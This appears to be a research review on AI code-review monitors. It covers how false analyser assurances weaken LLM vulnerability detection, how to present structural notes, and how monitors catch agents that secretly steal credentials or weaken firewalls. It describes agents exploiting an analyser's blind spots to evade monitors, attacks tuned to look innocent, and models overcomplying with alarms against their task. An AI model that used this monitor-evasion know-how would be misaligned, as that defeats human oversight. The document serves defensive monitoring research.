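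Liu and Gao later tested seven more models. False assurances lowered accuracy by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. The other three models showed no significant drop. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy doesn't always show how much a model defers to the analyser's report. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable can't flag many more after a false alarm, and it will probably keep flagging vulnerable functions after a false assurance. Qwen-plus flagged 77% of functions when given true notes, which may be why neither kind of false note seemed to affect it much.

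Liu and Gao therefore measure how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claims:

Δ_as = P(SAFE | false assurance) − P(SAFE | true notes), on vulnerable functions

Δ_al = P(VULNERABLE | false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes), on patched functions

A = Δ_as − Δ_al

Each shift lies between −1 and 1. The asymmetry A is positive if false assurances shift verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do.

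For the first four configurations, the average Δ_as was +0.03 and the average Δ_al was −0.10. In other words, false assurances led to 3 more "safe" verdicts per 100 vulnerable functions, and false alarms led to 10 fewer "vulnerable" verdicts per 100 patched ones. The asymmetry is

A = 0.03 − (−0.10) = 0.13

Most of this value comes from false alarms that backfired, not from trust in assurances, so A is not the share of flaws that a monitor would miss. It also doesn't measure total deference, because a model that followed every assurance and every alarm could score zero.

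Liu and Gao defined A after seeing the results for these four configurations, so they tested it on seven more models, writing down their hypothesis and planned analysis beforehand. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% interval from +0.10 to +0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. This time, most of the asymmetry came from assurances, which raised the share of "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions by 11 percentage points.

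This is good evidence that the asymmetry isn't limited to one model or vendor. However, the registration was internal, and no outside party recorded its date.

### How large is the effect?

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Qwen-plus had seemed unaffected on the study set, but its detection fell by 11 points on the new pairs.

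Combining the sets gives a drop of 8 points for each model, based on 290 vulnerable functions for deepseek-chat and 224 for qwen-plus. Liu and Gao hadn't planned this calculation, but it is probably a better guide for these two models than the result from any one set.

Suppose 1,000 harmful changes reach a monitor and 100 of them come with a false assurance from the analyser. If the monitor's detection rate on those 100 fell by 8 points, it would miss about eight more changes. That effect is modest if the analyser seldom gives false assurances, but an agent that knew the analyser's weaknesses could make them much more common by writing code that triggers them.

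False assurances from real analysers may also be harder to detect than invented ones. A model can refute "line 3 checks `i < len`" by looking at line 3, but it has to trace the pointer to refute an assurance that depends on an alias the analyser missed. The effect could therefore be larger in practice, but it could also be smaller, because production tools word their reports differently and many never list the checks they found.

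The study covers single C and C++ functions from human-written projects, with accidental flaws. In most of the sets, the functions have at most 150 lines. Most of the models ran without reasoning, and the others used a low reasoning setting. The study doesn't show how a monitor would treat a report on a large change made by an agent, where checking every claim would take much more work.

### An alarm starts a search and an assurance ends one

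Liu and Gao suggest that this happens because the model looks for whatever an alarm reports as missing, but moves on to other operations after an assurance, which implies that somebody has already done the work.

The models' written answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed the false note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. For Kimi K3, the figures were 61% and 24%. When deepseek-chat accepted an assurance, it often repeated it as fact and continued with the rest of the function. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances. These figures come from a search for phrases that reject a note, which missed about a quarter of the rejections that annotators found.

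Perhaps false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that no check exists rather than find one that does. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat whether each claim was true, without asking for a security verdict.

| Claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
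| True assurance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True concern | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked, the model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms, so it can usually detect false assurances. The gap in the audits probably comes mainly from claims the model never checked.

Difficulty still seems to have some effect. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

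Deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true concerns (last row of the table). Some of its success against false alarms may therefore come from a general tendency to reject alarms rather than from checking them carefully.

The proposed explanation resembles automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes this bias to how people allocate attention. The resemblance doesn't prove that models work the same way. Liu and Gao also suggest that training may make models too agreeable, or that a prompt about security may make alarms stand out more than assurances. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

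### A bare verdict instead of a specific claim

An earlier tool may pass on only its verdict, without naming a line or a check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 PrimeVul pairs. They left the code unchanged and added a sentence saying that an automated security analysis had marked it "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The table gives the results for six of the models.

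| Model | Recall, no verdict | Recall, "SAFE" | Recall, "VULNERABLE" | FPR, no verdict | FPR, "SAFE" | FPR, "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2% | 28.3% | 69.2% | 49.4% | 23.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 61.2% | 89.2% | 63.5% | 51.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3% | 20.9% | 48.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 20.3% | 45.7% | 27.9% | 18.2% | 38.5% |
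| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 85.0% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 88.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 81.1% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 77.7% |

The first four models shifted their answers towards the earlier verdict. With "SAFE" in the prompt, LLaMA 3.3 missed almost half of the flaws it would otherwise have caught. Mistral Small 3 and GPT 5.2 shifted away from the verdict, and GPT 5.2 became less likely to flag code that the analysis had supposedly marked vulnerable.

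In every row, recall and the false-positive rate rise or fall together. The earlier verdict changed how often the models flagged code, but made them hardly any better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models which changed their answer to "vulnerable" often named a flaw that didn't exist.

Bare verdicts don't show the same consistent asymmetry as specific claims. A, calculated from these figures with no verdict as the baseline, ranges from −0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +0.13 for Qwen3 Coder. One possible reason is that a bare "VULNERABLE" doesn't identify what the model should look for, as "`i` has no upper bound" does.

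The prompts also differed. Shahriar and colleagues told the models not to explain their thinking and limited the explanation in the answer to ten words, while Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning. A monitor that reasons step by step might depend less on the earlier verdict.

Anyone who can write the text around a code change can exploit this effect. Shahriar and colleagues found that reassuring details made several models miss most of the flaws they had caught before.

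### When the report has no findings

A report with no findings may mean that the code is safe, that the tool has no rule for the flaw, or that the tool couldn't analyse the relevant part. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known patterns, identified none of the known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, and for one plugin it reported nothing. Semgrep might have found more with better rules.

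How much an empty report should reassure a monitor depends on the kind of flaw. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit, another analyser, on working Python programs that models had written. From their counts for programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one can calculate how often a program with no findings was insecure:

| Benchmark | Insecure, all working programs | Insecure, programs with no findings |
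|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, the tools flagged only 9 of 215 insecure programs, so an empty report was almost no evidence that a program was secure. On BaxBench, programs with no findings were slightly more likely to be insecure than the average program. An empty report was stronger evidence of security on RiskyPy, but that benchmark contains only tasks on which these tools tend to raise alarms, and just 22 of its programs had no findings.

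A careful monitor would therefore hardly change its verdict after an empty report from a tool that misses most flaws. We don't know whether language models are that careful. Liu and Gao didn't test empty reports. They compared false assurances with true notes, and when they gave the model no notes, they didn't tell it that any tool had run.

Shahriar and colleagues also ran a milder version of their test, which gives an indirect idea of what might happen. They wrote only that the code had "passed the pre-merge security checks". Recall fell by 23 points for LLaMA 3.3, by 8 to 9 points for LLaMA 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3, and by 2 to 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder. It rose by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.1. But "passed" is a positive statement and may reassure a model more than an empty list would.

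Liu and Gao also deleted all the assurances from their false notes. This should have left deepseek-chat with a list of sensitive operations and no concerns about the relevant ones, which is close to an empty report. Detection did not recover, so the missing concerns may have misled the model as much as the false assurances had. The test was exploratory and used only one model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. If models also overlook problems that an analyser doesn't flag, adding one could make a monitor worse at finding the flaws that the analyser can't detect.

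### Obeying an alarm that conflicts with the task

Models sometimes accept an analyser's alarms. Lunghi and colleagues studied how a model responds to alarms while it is writing code. Their system runs the analyser Semgrep after each new line. When Semgrep raises an alarm, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

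One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment it ran in. Semgrep has a rule against that setting because it can expose a server to attackers. The models removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had raised an alarm and the version written without guidance worked. Two of the three models always removed it. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

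Deference may not explain all 79 cases. If a model wrote the setting again, it would trigger the same alarm and the system would make it start the program from the beginning, so the models faced repeated pressure to comply with the alarm. The result also covers only one rule, and many of the cases are repeated attempts at the same tasks. With another rule, which flags web requests to addresses computed at run time, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases.

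This alarm and the ones in Liu and Gao's study were wrong in different ways, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that models reject false alarms. Their alarms reported a missing check that was actually there, so a model could refute them by reading the code. Semgrep's alarm accurately described the server. It was inappropriate only because the task required the setting it flagged, which a model couldn't learn from the code.

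A code monitor could face the same problem. If an agent opens a network port because the task requires it, an analyser may correctly report the open port, and the monitor has to judge whether the task justifies it. No experiment here tests whether models overcomply when reviewing code as well as when writing it. If they do, an analyser's alarms could add false positives even when every alarm describes the code correctly.

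### Trust in other tools

Models also rely too much on tools other than code analysers. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from web search, a code executor and another language model. On average, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Some agents did so even after questioning the result in their reasoning, or even stating the correct answer, so a model that expresses doubt about a tool's claim may still accept it.

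Stronger models are not necessarily more sceptical. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network to classify items in networks of linked text. The agents adopted its output almost automatically, and the stronger models did so more completely, even though they had better alternatives. Liu and Gao's results show no such simple pattern. Kimi K3 lost 19 points when given false assurances, while Kimi K2.6 was hardly affected because it flagged most functions anyway.

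Trusting the analyser too little can also make results worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) examines warnings about Android kernel drivers. In its system, a language model reconstructs the context that the analyser needs, and the analyser makes the final decision. When the researchers let the model make that decision instead, it mostly agreed with the analyser. In the few cases where it disagreed, it discarded confirmed bugs without removing more false alarms overall.

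## How should structural evidence be given to a monitor?

It is probably safest to keep the source code in the prompt, put short structural notes beside it, and have a separate call check any claim in the notes that the code is safe. In the main experiment, such a check raised one model's detection of vulnerable functions from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances. A second model gained half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. Rewording the notes seemed to work even better at first, but the gain mostly disappeared on new functions. There is less evidence about letting a monitor query an analyser, or about scoring text and structure separately.

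### Eight ways to present the same notes

Models tend to verify an analyser's warnings but accept its assurances that code is safe. Liu and Gao tested eight ways of presenting the analyser's notes to deepseek-chat, looking for one that would make models verify both. The table shows how each presentation changed detection of vulnerable functions when the notes falsely listed the missing check as present.

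| Change | Sample | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Study set | +11 points |
| Delete all assurances | Study set | none |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | Study set | +18 points |
| Print the source line that each note cites | Study set | none |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
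| Check claims in a separate call and show the refuted ones as contradicted | Development set | +13 points |
| Have the model judge the code first, then reconsider with the notes | Development set | +5 points |
| Combine judging first with showing the refuted claims | Development set | +6 points |

Surprisingly, printing the cited line beside the note had no effect. For example, a note might describe line 12 as a check for negative numbers when the line printed beside it is only `return -1;`, and the model still didn't use the contradiction.

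Deleting the assurances isn't a solution either, because it cut detection by 10 points when the notes were true. Perhaps an accurate list of existing checks makes a missing one easier to notice.

Rewording appeared to be clearly the best option on the study set, but it helped less on other functions. On the study set, the model caught 16 vulnerable functions that it had missed with the ordinary wording, and missed only one that it had caught before. When Liu and Gao tried the new wording on 66 vulnerable functions from other pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%. The model gained ten functions and lost five, a split that chance would often produce (p = 0.30).

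An approximate 95% interval for that second gain is −4 to +19 points, so the rewording may still help. The new functions also had a wider range of flaws, and some were longer. But Liu and Gao had picked the best of four strategies and measured its gain on the same functions, which favours a strategy that scored well by chance. They therefore developed the other four strategies on a separate set, chose one, and tested it once on 300 unseen pairs.

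### Checking one false note, step by step

The strategy they chose was to check each claim in a separate call and show the refuted ones. One of their false notes concerns a function in gpac, a multimedia program. In simplified form, the vulnerable code is:

```c
10  int pps_id = read_number(stream);
11  if (pps_id > 255)
12      return -1;
13  pps = &table[pps_id];
```

The check rejects numbers that are too large but allows negative ones, so line 13 can point to memory before the start of the table. These are the notes, with a false assurance in the second claim:

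```
table[pps_id], line 13
  holds here: pps_id <= 255
  holds here: pps_id >= 0 is checked (line 12)
```

The first call receives the numbered function and the list of claims. Its prompt doesn't ask whether the function is vulnerable. It asks the model to quote the code that decides each claim and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. A correct reply would be:

```json
[{"id": 1, "status": "CONFIRMED", "quote": "if (pps_id > 255) return -1;"},
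 {"id": 2, "status": "REFUTED",   "quote": "return -1;"}]
```

A program then rewrites the notes. It keeps confirmed claims, marks unclear ones, and moves refuted ones to a separate list:

```
table[pps_id], line 13
  holds here: pps_id <= 255

Contradicted by the code:
  table[pps_id]: pps_id >= 0 is checked (line 12)
```

The second call runs the normal audit with the rewritten notes instead of the originals. The right answer here is "vulnerable", because nothing prevents a negative index.

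On the unseen pairs, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. It newly detected 23 functions and newly missed 6 (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes about the relevant operations didn't change. Qwen-plus's detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, with 15 functions newly detected and 7 newly missed (p = 0.13), but its detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Both of Qwen-plus's changes could be due to chance.

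The 12-point gain may overstate how much the check would help with a real analyser. Liu and Gao wrote each false assurance about the safeguard that was missing, so once the first call refutes it, the audit prompt practically points to the flaw. A real analyser's mistakes won't always be about the operation that matters. On the same functions, deepseek-chat caught only about 60% with true notes, fewer than it caught when false notes were refuted. The hint in the refutation would explain this, and also why withholding the refuted claims helped only half as much as showing them.

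In the checking call, deepseek-chat confirmed some false assurances and refuted nearly half of the true concerns. The audit prompt includes a statement that a separate step has checked every claim, which could make a wrongly confirmed assurance more convincing, and an instruction not to rely on the refuted concerns. An operator could avoid discounting true concerns by checking only the assurances and passing every concern through, but none of the eight strategies did this.

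The procedure doubles the number of calls, so 100,000 changes would need 200,000 calls. The cost should be less than double, because the checking call returns a short list instead of a full audit, but the model still has to read the function twice. If the operator checks only assurances, reports that contain none don't need a second call.

### Judging the code before seeing the notes

Having the model commit to a verdict first did little to counter false assurances, but it was the only strategy that made true notes more useful. On the development set, it raised accuracy with all the true notes by 5 points over the ordinary presentation (p = 0.023). Liu and Gao didn't repeat this on the unseen pairs.

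The improvement may have come from the wording of the follow-up prompt rather than from the order. The prompt warned that the tool is sometimes wrong and told the model to keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a reason to change. In Liu and Gao's pilot, a model that revisited its verdict in light of the analyser's concerns judged two fewer pairs correctly than when it simply received the facts. Of the seven verdicts it changed, five became false alarms on patched functions.

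### Hints beside an agent's actions

Those tests all used single functions written by people. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) gave structural hints to monitors of an AI agent. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did system-administration jobs while secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. The 1,037 attacks came from the hard part of MonitoringBench, whose developers had refined them to look less suspicious to monitors. The researchers set the detection threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on harmless runs.

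Ben-Levi and colleagues used two-stage monitors, a design they took from a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues on how access to information affects sabotage detection. An extractor read the agent's tool calls and their outputs, but not its reasoning, and picked out at least ten important steps. An evaluator saw only those steps and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

The hints had three sources:

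- a provenance graph, which links steps that touch the same file or other resource, such as one that writes a script and a much later one that runs it;
- two security scanners, which flag passwords, keys and known dangerous patterns;
- a task contract, which another model writes from the task description alone, and which fixed rules compare with what the agent did.

The contract states what the agent may do, which program graphs do not. The extractor's prompt placed each hint next to the step it described and ended with an index. The evaluator received the hints with the exact tool call and output.

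Hints improved all six monitors' overall ranking of attacks above harmless runs and raised five monitors' recall at the 5% limit. The weakest monitors gained up to 19 percentage points and somewhat stronger ones up to 8. Qwen3.6-Flash reached 51.8% recall, so it missed nearly half of the attacks.

Part of the gain may come from the prompts. Ben-Levi and colleagues used separate development data to refine the prompts for the version with hints, then removed the instructions about hints to make the comparison version. They did not tune the comparison version in the same way.

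The result is also weak evidence about graphs specifically. In a smaller test with 200 attacks, removing only the provenance graph lowered Qwen3.6-Flash's recall from 51% to 44%, but raised GPT-4.1-mini's from 18% to 28% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 43% to 51%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the graph itself could help or hurt recall.

The hints changed the kind of mistake that monitors made. Without them, about half of the 1,200 misses that Ben-Levi and colleagues examined were attacks the monitor hadn't noticed. With hints, such misses became much rarer, and in a larger share of the remaining misses the monitor described the harmful action correctly but then accepted an innocent explanation for it or scored it too low.

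To address this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model add an explanation of how the agent might be deceiving the monitor. They tried three tones, again on 200 attacks:

| Recall at 5% FPR | No explanation | Neutral | Measured | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 31% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% | 47% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 42% | 54% | 60% |

The best tone differed for each monitor. As with the reworded assurances, the gain from picking the highest number in each row will probably be smaller on new attacks.

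Nearly all of these hints are alarms, a kind of claim that models tend to check. The prompts also describe hints as fallible and instruct the evaluator to compare them with the raw action. An attack that triggers no hint may be the greater danger, because the monitor then focuses on other steps.

### Should the graph replace the source?

The evidence favours keeping the source code when giving a monitor a graph, because the graph's edges don't show a changed constant or comparison. In RepBench, adding source code to the same graph lowered accuracy slightly, but the drop could be noise.

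The infrastructure monitor in *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats* also receives its structural comparison alongside the raw diff. Its advantage over the diff-only monitor shows how much the comparison helps. Neither that paper's abstract nor *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety* gives a score for the comparison without the diff, so they don't isolate the diff's contribution.

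When the source and the structural evidence are too long to give together, shortening the source makes more sense than dropping it. Ben-Levi and colleagues' evaluator similarly receives a small part of the record in full. The evaluator is also where a stronger model helps most. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3.6-Flash as the evaluator raised recall from 18% to 46%, while replacing only the extractor raised it to 31%.

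### In the prompt or on request?

An operator can let the monitor query structural facts instead of putting them in the prompt. The monitor might look up every caller of a function, read two of them, and ignore the rest of the project. This keeps the prompt short, but it works only if the monitor makes the right queries.

*Wake 5* (Gattermayer and Převrátil, 2026) tested this on a production blockchain program written in Go. Three GPT-5.6 models reviewed the same cases with and without eleven tools for finding definitions, references, callers and similar facts. The main comparison covers 55 known bugs and 79 cases with no real bug. The cases were security-review questions about existing code, not sabotage by an agent.

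| Model | Bugs found, with / without tools | Non-bugs dismissed, with / without tools | Runs that used the tools | Change in model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 38 / 39 | 70 / 69 | 76% | +8.1% |
| Terra | 32 / 34 | 70 / 66 | 32% | 0.0% |
| Luna | 32 / 32 | 67 / 63 | 96% | +12.7% |

The tools didn't help any model find more bugs. All three models dismissed slightly more of the non-bugs when they had the tools, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for Luna's change in recall runs from −9 to +9 points.

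Terra hardly used the tools, so its result reflects that low use more than the value of the information. Luna used them in almost every run and found exactly as many bugs. Gattermayer and Převrátil point out that no tool provided the information an audit depends on, such as whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation.

Codebadger, the system in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026), offers tools closer to those questions. A model can call these tools to get a slice, a taint path or a bounds check. Codebadger runs the analysis on Joern's graph, so the model doesn't have to write Joern queries, which general-purpose models did badly in *LLMxCPG*. The evidence for codebadger is a set of case studies, which don't show how often a monitor would miss a flaw with and without it.

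None of these experiments compares putting facts in a monitor's prompt with letting the same monitor retrieve them through tools. Accurate notes in the prompt barely helped in Liu and Gao's study, so neither method has shown a clear benefit for finding flaws in existing code. For agent-written changes, a sensible compromise would be to always include a short list of structural changes and offer tools for investigating them. The monitor would then see a deleted check even if it didn't search for one. It would still need to treat tool output with care, since an incomplete list of callers looks the same as a complete one.

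### One judgement or two scores?

The infrastructure monitor uses one model to judge the text and the structure together. An operator could instead run a text monitor and a structural monitor separately, and send a change to a person if either flags it.

Whether this helps depends on how much their catches overlap. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 changes are sabotaged and reviewers can handle about 1,000 false alarms. One monitor that uses the whole allowance catches 70 attacks. With two monitors, each gets half the allowance, so its threshold must be higher. Say that each then catches 60. The number caught by at least one is

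60 + 60 − (number caught by both)

| Arrangement | Caught by both | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor with the whole allowance | – | 70 |
| Two monitors that catch the same attacks | 60 | 60 |
| Two monitors that share most catches | 50 | 70 |
| Two monitors whose catches are independent | 36 | 84 |
| Two monitors that differ as much as possible | 20 | 100 |

If the two monitors share more than 50 catches, the operator would do better with one. The table assumes that their false alarms don't overlap. If they did, the thresholds could be a little lower.

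Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest combining monitors with and without hints, in case an attacker learns to avoid triggering the hints. They expect the combination would do at least as well as the monitor without hints. But with a fixed number of false alarms, it could do worse, as in the second row.

Text monitors seem to catch much of the same unsafe code. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open-weight models on Python solutions, some with backdoors added by another model. The score measures performance only at false-positive rates up to 10%, and a perfect monitor scores 1 while guessing scores 0.05. The best single monitor scored 0.803 and the best pair 0.808, a difference that could come from picking the best of many pairs. When Jha chose monitors on one set of backdoors and tested them on others, the best single monitor scored 0.733, higher than every panel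 chosen this way.

An operator choosing a second monitor should count the attacks that only that monitor catches at the threshold they plan to use, rather than look for one whose scores disagree with the first monitor's. Two monitors can disagree because each recognises attacks that the other misses, or because one of them is bad. Jha found that the correlation between two monitors' scores barely predicted how much combining them would help.

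Earlier work by Koran and colleagues, whose data Jha used, was more favourable to panels, with 94.6% of diverse five-monitor panels beating one call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha's test was harder because it compared each panel with its own best member. Koran and colleagues also suggested that signals that don't come from language models might make panels more resistant, but they hadn't tested this.

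All of Jha's monitors read the same text, so a structural monitor's mistakes could well differ more from theirs. In *hacktrace*, for example, structural features were much better than Qwen3-8B at detecting edited tests but slightly worse at detecting stored answers. A structural monitor that ignores constants and a text monitor that reads them should also fail on different backdoors.

Separate scores also protect against false assurances from the analyser, provided the operator flags a change whenever either score is high. The text monitor doesn't receive the analyser's report, so the report can't affect its score. Averaging the scores would remove this protection. If the text monitor gives 0.8 and the structural monitor gives 0.1, the average is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the change. The drawback of separate scores is that the structural monitor might keep raising alarms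 that a single model with all the evidence can dismiss using the task description.

The gain from using two scores also has to exceed the gain from running one monitor twice, which is a simpler use of the same money. When Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged two passes of the same evaluator, Qwen3.6-Flash's recall rose from 51% to 57%, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at 43%. With five passes, recall rose to 60% and 49%, respectively. A fair test would therefore compare a text monitor plus a structural one with two runs of the text monitor, at the same total number of false alarms.
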